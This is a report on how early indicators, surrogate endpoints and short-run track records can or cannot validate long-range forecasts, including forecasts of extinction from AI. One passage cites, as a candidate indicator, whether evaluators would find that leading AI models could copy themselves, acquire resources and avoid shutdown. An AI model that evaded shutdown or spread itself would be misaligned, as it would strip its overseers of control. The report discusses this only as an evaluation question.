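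In a second survey, in early 2024, the superforecasters considered combinations of four indicators. Their average probability of extinction had risen, independently of the indicators, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94%. Two of the seven participants had changed their forecasts substantially, one from 1% to 4.2%. The group would multiply its forecast by 10.7 if all four indicators came true and by 0.3 if none did. Several moderately informative events may therefore add up to strong evidence, but measuring their combined effect required asking each person about sixteen scenarios.

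### Looking for evidence that would settle an argument

Good indicators might also help people who disagree about the distant future, if they could agree in advance on what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, a peer-reviewed account of the study, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

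The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that divides them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They read background material, argued on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could describe the opposing arguments well but had barely changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

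The researchers and participants proposed about 250 indicators. They turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and examined four questions more closely, at about an hour each. Several popular topics had no value as indicators for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release.

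Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030 (1.15% of the maximum informativeness). For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved (2.43%). The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast at all in response to the alignment researchers' answers.

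These answers make sense if the participants' peers will have seen evidence by 2030 that nobody has today. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation, although some participants may simply defer to their peers. Such an indicator doesn't show what the evidence might be, and it would mislead badly if the peers all changed their views in the same direction for a poor reason.

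The researchers used a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find indicators that might bring the groups together. It estimates how much closer two people's views will be once they know the answer to a question. The best candidate for 2030 was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of that year that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

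The researchers illustrate the calculation with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the indicator | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A compromise between their two forecasts gives the indicator a 22% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the gap should shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5.35%. They base that percentage on a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of only about 1.0 point. By either calculation, the best indicator that 22 people could find in two months would leave about 95% of the disagreement unresolved.

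If the question resolves yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They are expected to move closer only if it resolves no, which would reassure Yael. It could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until after its deadline at the end of 2030. An indicator that helps mainly when something doesn't happen therefore provides most of its benefit only after its deadline.

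The difficulty is partly mathematical, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. No indicator can therefore be expected to bring the typical sceptic far towards 20%. The participants may also have missed better questions, or very little of what will decide the matter by 2100 may be visible by 2030.

One of the 33 quick questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. In substance this has already happened, and AI systems now do it regularly. The median sceptic had given it a 20% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant 10%. By the participants' own forecasts, the answer should settle very little, since the question was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic.

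### Do people change their minds as they predict?

The adversarial collaboration gives some reason for doubt. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts. Yet six of the eleven lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited the growing political response to AI. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of that response.

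Answers also depended on how the researchers asked. They asked two versions of a question about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two separate disasters, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median forecast among concerned participants was a 37% risk of catastrophe if this happened. In the hour-long version, which was worded somewhat differently, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast of 25%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

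Both reactions make sense, because such disasters would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting in time. But an indicator is of limited use if people worried about the same outcome can't agree on whether it is good or bad news. The value-of-information formula doesn't reveal this problem because it gives a high score to any indicator that would change the forecast a lot, in either direction. Two forecasters can therefore give an indicator the same high score and draw opposite conclusions when it resolves.

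### A bet that resolved

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a long-running disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Christiano expected it to be fairly gradual, while Yudkowsky expected it to be abrupt. In late 2021 they looked for a nearer event that they would forecast differently, and settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%.

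In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted the first AI gold for 2035 and experts for 2030.

The likelihood ratio shows how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the result's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other, here 16% ÷ 8% = 2. Someone who had thought Christiano and Yudkowsky equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved from 50% to 52% for Christiano. By FRI's measure, the bet scored about 1.1% of the maximum before it resolved, close to the average for the 2030 questions from the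 interviews.

Even that modest factor of two overstates the medal's value as evidence about takeoff, because it reflects everything the two men believed that bore on the question, including how hard Olympiad problems are for computers and how much effort companies would devote to them. The evidence about takeoff itself depends on how likely the medal was if takeoff will be abrupt, compared with how likely it was if takeoff will be gradual. Rapid but steady progress could easily have produced a gold medal by 2025. If the probabilities were 16% for an abrupt takeoff and 14% for a gradual one, someone who had considered the two equally likely would raise their probability of an abrupt takeoff only from 50% to 53%.

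## When does an early indicator mislead?

Nobody can check an indicator of extinction against the outcome, but researchers in medicine and economics have sometimes waited long enough to compare an early measurement with the result it stood for. Medical researchers call a measurement a surrogate endpoint when it replaces the outcome patients care about, as tumour size replaces survival in cancer trials. Some surrogates have predicted the outcome well, and some have indicated the opposite of what happened.

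### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. Researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned those patients to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate measure, extra beats, had already improved in everyone they compared.

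In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 among 743 taking a placebo.

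Other early signs gave no warning. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were equally common in both groups, and the researchers could not explain how the drugs had killed people. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients. A forecaster could have used them to identify the patients at greatest risk and still been badly wrong about what would happen when a drug removed the extra beats.

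### Prentice's criterion

In the same year as the first CAST results, the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome. Under his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The most demanding condition he derived is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

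Imagine a drug that raises a surrogate by 10 units, each of which is worth an extra 0.5 months of life. The surrogate alone suggests a gain of five months. But the drug also damages the liver, which the surrogate doesn't register, and this costs the patient eight months. The net effect is

10 × 0.5 − 8 = −3

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with longer life, but the treatment shortens life. A larger trial of the surrogate would only measure the treatment's effect on the surrogate more precisely.

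An early indicator can also mislead when a hidden common cause affects both it and the outcome, even if the treatment has no side effects. Suppose half of all antibiotics research teams are strong. Strong teams find a promising compound within three years 80% of the time and eventually succeed 50% of the time, while for weak teams the figures are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that, for a team of given strength, finding a compound early makes no difference to eventual success. In past records, teams with an early compound would still have succeeded 42% of the time and the rest only 18%, because most early compounds came from strong teams. A foundation that bought every team a machine guaranteeing an early compound might therefore expect 42% of them to succeed, but only 30% would, the same as without the machine.

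*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that early outcomes can fail Prentice's test even when a treatment acts entirely through them, if they share a common cause with the long-term outcome. Ignoring that common cause leads researchers to overestimate the long-term effect.

A surrogate may meet Prentice's criterion for one treatment and fail it for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out, so a good record with old drugs doesn't guarantee that it will work for a new one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is also awkward to use, because checking it requires a trial that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, and researchers who have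 that trial no longer need the surrogate for that treatment.

### Cancer drugs on early approval

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs. Each approval is in effect a forecast that the drug will benefit patients, and many of these forecasts have now resolved.

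*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one drug against one type of cancer. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, nobody yet knew whether the drug extended life. The drug extended life in 47% of the 57 approvals with a known result.

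Confirmation often relied on surrogates as well. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, 25 with evidence of longer survival and 26 on the basis of surrogate endpoints. About half of the official "yes" resolutions therefore came from checking one surrogate against another.

Survival is a strict test, since a drug can help patients without prolonging their lives. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA had granted since 1992 and later converted to full approval. The confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 34 of them. Of the 98 trials that could be rated on a European scale that also counts side effects and quality of life, 46 showed a high benefit. Edward Cliff presented a smaller cohort, of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, to the American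 Association for Cancer Research (AACR). In that cohort, 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit, although the FDA had converted 63% (AACR, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024).

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. Some of the researchers worked at Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The evidence also comes from ordinary care, where doctors choose who gets a new drug, so the patients who received it may have been healthier to begin with.

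A surrogate that is wrong half the time can still be worth acting on. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and four shortened patients' lives on average. The extra cost was about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually treat as good value. Whether the policy was right depends on how much the few large successes are worth, which a count of successes and failures leaves out.

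This record suggests that when the foundation tests its own indicators, favorable results will tend to arrive first. In Tibau and colleagues' data, drugs that extended survival reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, and the others took 3.7. Anyone who judged the surrogates by the confirmations available after two or three years would overrate them.

The record is also limited to drugs that passed early testing. It shows how often a promising surrogate result led to longer survival, but not how often an ineffective drug produces a promising result, because companies seldom run long trials of drugs that fail early. Without that false-alarm rate, the foundation couldn't correct its adviser's scores for the surrogate's errors.

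### Combining many early measures

If one surrogate misses some of the ways a treatment works, researchers can measure several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from all the early measures together, using records of people for whom both are known. They then run an experiment with the new treatment, collect the same early measures, and use the formula to predict each participant's long-run outcome. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

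In the simplest version, each early measure gets a fixed weight. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in past records, each maths point goes with $100 more a year in adult earnings and each reading point with $50. The predicted effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50 = $500 a year. The weights come from data, so nobody has to decide how much reading matters compared with maths.

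The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that nothing that affects the results also influenced who got the treatment, apart from recorded differences such as age; randomisation ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early measures. Comparability means that people with the same early results have the same long-run prospects in the past records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions have no testable implications when the early results and the outcome come from separate datasets, which is always the case when the method is needed.

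To test it anyway, they used a case where the answer was already known. In the 1980s, California ran a programme called GAIN to help welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people to take part or not, and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and fitted their formula to 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had taken part there.

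| Estimated effect on employment in Riverside | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual nine-year average | 6.4 |
| Average over the first six quarters | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index, using one quarter | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index, using three quarters | 4.2 |
| Surrogate index, using six quarters | 6.1 |

Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly double the true figure. With six quarters of data, the index was almost exactly right. The nine-year average includes those six quarters, which made the test easier. But the index was also close for the remaining thirty quarters, for which it in effect predicted an average of 5.0 points, compared with an actual average of about 5.3.

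Knowing when to trust the index is harder. With one quarter of data, its estimate of 1.1 points would have looked precise, with a standard error of only 0.3. Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they had data for the other thirty. With six quarters, their direct tests supported surrogacy but rejected comparability, although the discrepancy was small. They also calculated that the effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without assuming surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without assuming comparability. Both ranges include zero, so they couldn't determine from the early data alone whether the programme had helped.

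Technology companies have more chances to check the method, because they run thousands of experiments in which randomly chosen users see a different version of a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix, where "long-term" meant two months, the index agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time. A rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results showed no significant effect. The index recommended 65% of the changes that the two-month results favoured, and those results supported 79% of its recommendations.

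*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They agreed that early and late effects seldom point in opposite directions, but there are exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts thought that an index works well only for experiments similar to those used to build it, and that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" for checking one. Adjusting an index's estimate brings back the personal judgment that the index was meant to remove, but the experts thought managers were right to do it if they knew how the new case differed from the old ones.

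### Questions with no precedent

To build an index for its antibiotics programme, the foundation would need records of how earlier programmes did at first and what they had achieved fifteen years later, which limits it to programmes that started by 2011. There may be only a few dozen of these, and a formula with twenty early measures could fit so few cases closely by chance.

Past and future results might not be comparable either. If chemists in 2005 needed years to find a compound that worked in animals, finding one showed that a team was good. If AI systems can propose thousands of candidates in 2028, the same result will be weaker evidence of a good team, and the old weights will be too high. The foundation wouldn't find out by how much until the 2040s.

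Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices, recording which early measures were sufficient in past studies of each kind of programme. This should work well for job training, which governments try repeatedly, but it cannot work for human extinction, which has never happened. A formula that always predicts survival fits the historical record perfectly, whatever early measures it includes. A forecaster could use smaller disasters as precedents instead, but people disagree about which of them resemble extinction closely enough.

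### The bet on metal prices

People can agree on an indicator but not on what it indicates, as a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon shows. Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, while Simon thought people would find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 they bet on the prices of five metals that Ehrlich chose: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

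The bet was an excellent forecasting question because it used public prices and a fixed date, and both sides accepted the result. But many commentators also took it as proof that resources weren't running out. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 to check how much the result depended on the dates. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets and 59.0% of the 83 possible 25-year bets. The actual bet, which began in 1980, covered one of the 15 worst decades for his side.

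Kiel and colleagues cite earlier analyses that favoured Simon. One found that he would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and a single bet over the whole century. Another found that he would have won a rematch in the 1990s. These results are compatible, because the 98 periods overlap heavily. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, and the record contains only ten separate decades. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce six or more heads 38% of the time, so winning 61% of the periods is weak evidence that prices tend to rise.

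More price data wouldn't settle the argument between Ehrlich and Simon over scarcity. Metal prices also respond to recessions, cartels, wars and speculation, as Kiel and colleagues note, and any of these can hide a change in scarcity for a decade. Ehrlich later offered Simon a bet on 15 other trends, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused, arguing that these trends might affect human welfare but didn't measure it. CAST could expose a bad surrogate because everyone agreed on how to count deaths, whereas Ehrlich and Simon had no agreed measure of scarcity to check metal prices against.

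### When people are rewarded for moving the indicator

The metals did have one advantage as an indicator, since neither man could do much to change their price. An indicator can stay informative for a long time if people only observe it, but once they are rewarded for moving it, they will look for the easiest way to do so, which may have nothing to do with the outcome. This is why a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

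Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms. In past experiments, changes that made people use a service more after 7 days also tended to make them use it more after 60. A team with a target for day 7 could meet it by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Many people would open the app when the notification arrived, but this wouldn't be a reason to expect more use in the long run, because the past correlation came from improvements to the product and the notification doesn't improve it.

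The foundation's best indicator, a promising compound by 2029, is open to the same problem. Suppose the foundation offers staff a bonus for finding one, and in half the cases where they would have had nothing, they relax their standards and report one anyway. Those programmes still have only a 10% chance of success. The chance of a yes rises from 40% to 70%, but the chance of success after a yes drops from 60% to 39%. The indicator's value of information falls from 24% of the maximum to about 8%. If the foundation doesn't realise this and still takes a yes to mean a 60% chance of success, it will be far too optimistic.

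Using several measures makes this kind of gaming harder. Athey and colleagues point out that a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without interesting anyone in the product, but it will do worse if the advertiser also measures time spent on the website. The foundation could similarly ask an outside laboratory to repeat the animal tests. Leaving the compound out of the staff's contract would help less than it might seem, because staff who know the foundation is watching for a compound will expect their next grant to depend on one.

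## Does accuracy on short questions show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

The foundation could test its adviser instead of looking for early signs from the antibiotics programme. It could ask the adviser several hundred questions that resolve within months, score the answers, and trust the forecast for 2041 if the scores were good. The substitute would then be the adviser's record on other questions.

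An AI adviser can build such a record quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI models and people. In its *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, and FRI projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced that they had. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objects that on questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters are given the current market price, and that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten that price. A forecaster can score well by copying the price, but few questions about 2041 have one. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes FRI's result, citing Metaculus contests in which human professionals remain well ahead, though it concedes that those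 questions are all short-term.

### Why skill might not carry over

Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened, change their minds by sensible amounts, and don't claim more confidence than they have. These habits should help at any horizon. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add that anyone who gives a good track record no weight must be certain that some break with the past has made it worthless.

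But short questions can fail to test what matters over a long period. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Over three months the chance is 0.5%, and a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.005 on average, almost the same as one who gives the true chance. Over fifteen years the chance is 26%, and the first forecaster scores 0.26 on average while the second scores 0.19. Hundreds of three-month questions would barely distinguish the two.

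Slow trends cause a similar problem. If one forecaster expects drug-resistant infections to grow by 2% a year and another expects 5%, their forecasts differ by less than 1% after three months and by more than 50% after fifteen years.

A good record can also come from one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who assumes that a particular candidate will win the next US presidential election and answers every question about 2025 politics accordingly. If the guess is right, this forecaster will probably outscore more careful rivals on dozens of questions.

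### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The most direct evidence comes from forecasts old enough to check. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants, who were also highly educated:

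| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "actual frequency" rows show the score for forecasting every case at the percentage of cases that turned out to be yes, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts easily beat that score at the longer horizons. On average, they gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years a 72% chance of doing so, compared with 52% from non-experts, and they were also less likely to raise false alarms. On borders, expertise made no difference at any horizon, and accuracy declined about two and a half times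 as fast as on the nuclear questions.

The group that led at five years still led at 25, but this is weaker evidence that skill carries over than it looks, because the horizons overlap. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 made the 1997 group's 5-, 10- and 25-year questions about Pakistan all resolve yes, so anyone who got the first right was likely to get the others right too. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, but the statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and participants spent only about a minute on each country.

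The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The proliferation experts put it at 5% and the others at 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007, and the experts did worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). When a catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best, whether or not they were right about the risk.

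The two groups gave almost the same chances of nuclear war 50 years ahead (29% and 30% by 2047) and 100 years ahead (40% and 42% by 2097). Knowing which group had the better record therefore makes almost no difference to the estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI looked for a link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe in a much larger group. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about outcomes as late as 2100. FRI rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed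 either group's views.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

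Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Trends were a poor guide to AI. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

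| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, whereas they had expected too little in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The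 two groups' similar overall accuracy may therefore hide real differences between them on particular subjects.

FRI then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a zero correlation means

The correlation compares accuracy on short questions with beliefs about 2100, which nobody can score yet, so it does not show that short-run skill is useless for judging long-range forecasts. Suppose half the participants put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, the other half put it at 20%, and the two halves are equally good at short questions. The correlation would be zero whichever half was right. Skill might carry over to long-range forecasts in both groups, and they could still disagree about something that no question resolved by 2025 had tested,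 such as whether people can control AI systems much more capable than themselves.

The 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, because luck affects the scores and several questions depended on the same developments. If the correlation between scores and true skill was 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as only 0.15. Even with complete data from all 169 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

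A strong correlation would have been hard to interpret too. People who expected rapid AI progress did better on the AI questions, and that expectation may also be why some of them worry about extinction. Their scores would show that they were right about the pace of progress, but not whether they were right about how dangerous it is.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect embarrassing feedback. If so, there is good reason not to extend trust from a person's short-run forecasts to their long-run ones. But the pattern would also appear if these participants sincerely believed that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes much more capable.

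More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030, including one that depends on whether a named philosopher says that human-level AI exists. FRI can then check whether accuracy at three years predicts accuracy at eight, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some mistakes can be spotted before the outcome is known. Someone who gives nuclear war a 1% chance each year, and treats the years as independent, should give it a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so answering 1% to both questions must be wrong. In the 25-year study, the proliferation experts came closest to this formula when they extended their forecasts to longer periods, and they were also the more accurate group.

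Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One concerns conditional probabilities. The foundation's adviser gave a promising compound a 40% chance of appearing and the programme a 60% chance of success if it did, so it must give a 24% chance to both happening (0.4 × 0.6). If it gives 35% when asked separately, its forecasts are inconsistent. The researchers measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster at its own odds. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

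OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on events and their opposites for questions from public forecasting sites, and 41% of the conditional checks. Models with more inconsistent forecasts tended to have worse Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The check on opposites was a less reliable guide to Brier scores, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

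The comparison covered only a few forecasters, built from eight language models. Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at most things. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. All the questions resolved in summer 2024. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, which can be used before anyone knows the answers. Using those checks to rank forecasters assumes that the link between consistency and accuracy holds over four years, but they have observed it only over a few months.

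Consistency may also stop predicting accuracy if developers aim for consistency directly. The researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and no more accurate. In an extreme case, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites perfectly while knowing nothing. That forecaster fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

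### Checking how forecasts change

A second test uses the changes in a single forecast over time. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50%. If a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

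Take someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads. She starts at 25%. The first coin lands heads, so she moves to 50%, and the second lands tails, so she ends at 0%. Her movement is

0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125

and her uncertainty has fallen by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. She has moved "too much", yet she made no mistake. Had the first coin landed tails, she would have gone straight to 0%, with movement of only 0.0625. Each case happens half the time, and the average is 0.1875, exactly equal to her initial uncertainty.

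The rule holds at every step. When a forecast changes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2p − 1) × (p − p′)

Under the reflection principle, forecasters who expect to revise a forecast up or down should already have done so. The difference p − p′ therefore averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

The foundation can therefore apply the test before 2041. If the adviser's forecast goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30% in two years, its movement is 0.08 and its uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such path could reflect good news followed by bad, but the same pattern across many programmes would show that the adviser overreacts.

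The path of a forecaster's probabilities on a single question is evidence against the forecaster only if it is very erratic. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone starts at 50% and responds correctly to evidence, total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, the equivalent of about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. No single path can show that a forecaster moves too little, because evidence sometimes builds up in tiny steps that all point the same way.

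For their main test, which pools many forecasts, they recommend data with total movement of at least 3. If the adviser revised each of a hundred long-range forecasts by five percentage points once a year, the total would take twelve years to reach 3.

Augenblick and Rabin had data from over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose probabilities moved unusually far on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news in 2027 about an outcome in 2041 will be weak evidence, so we should expect human forecasters to overreact to it.

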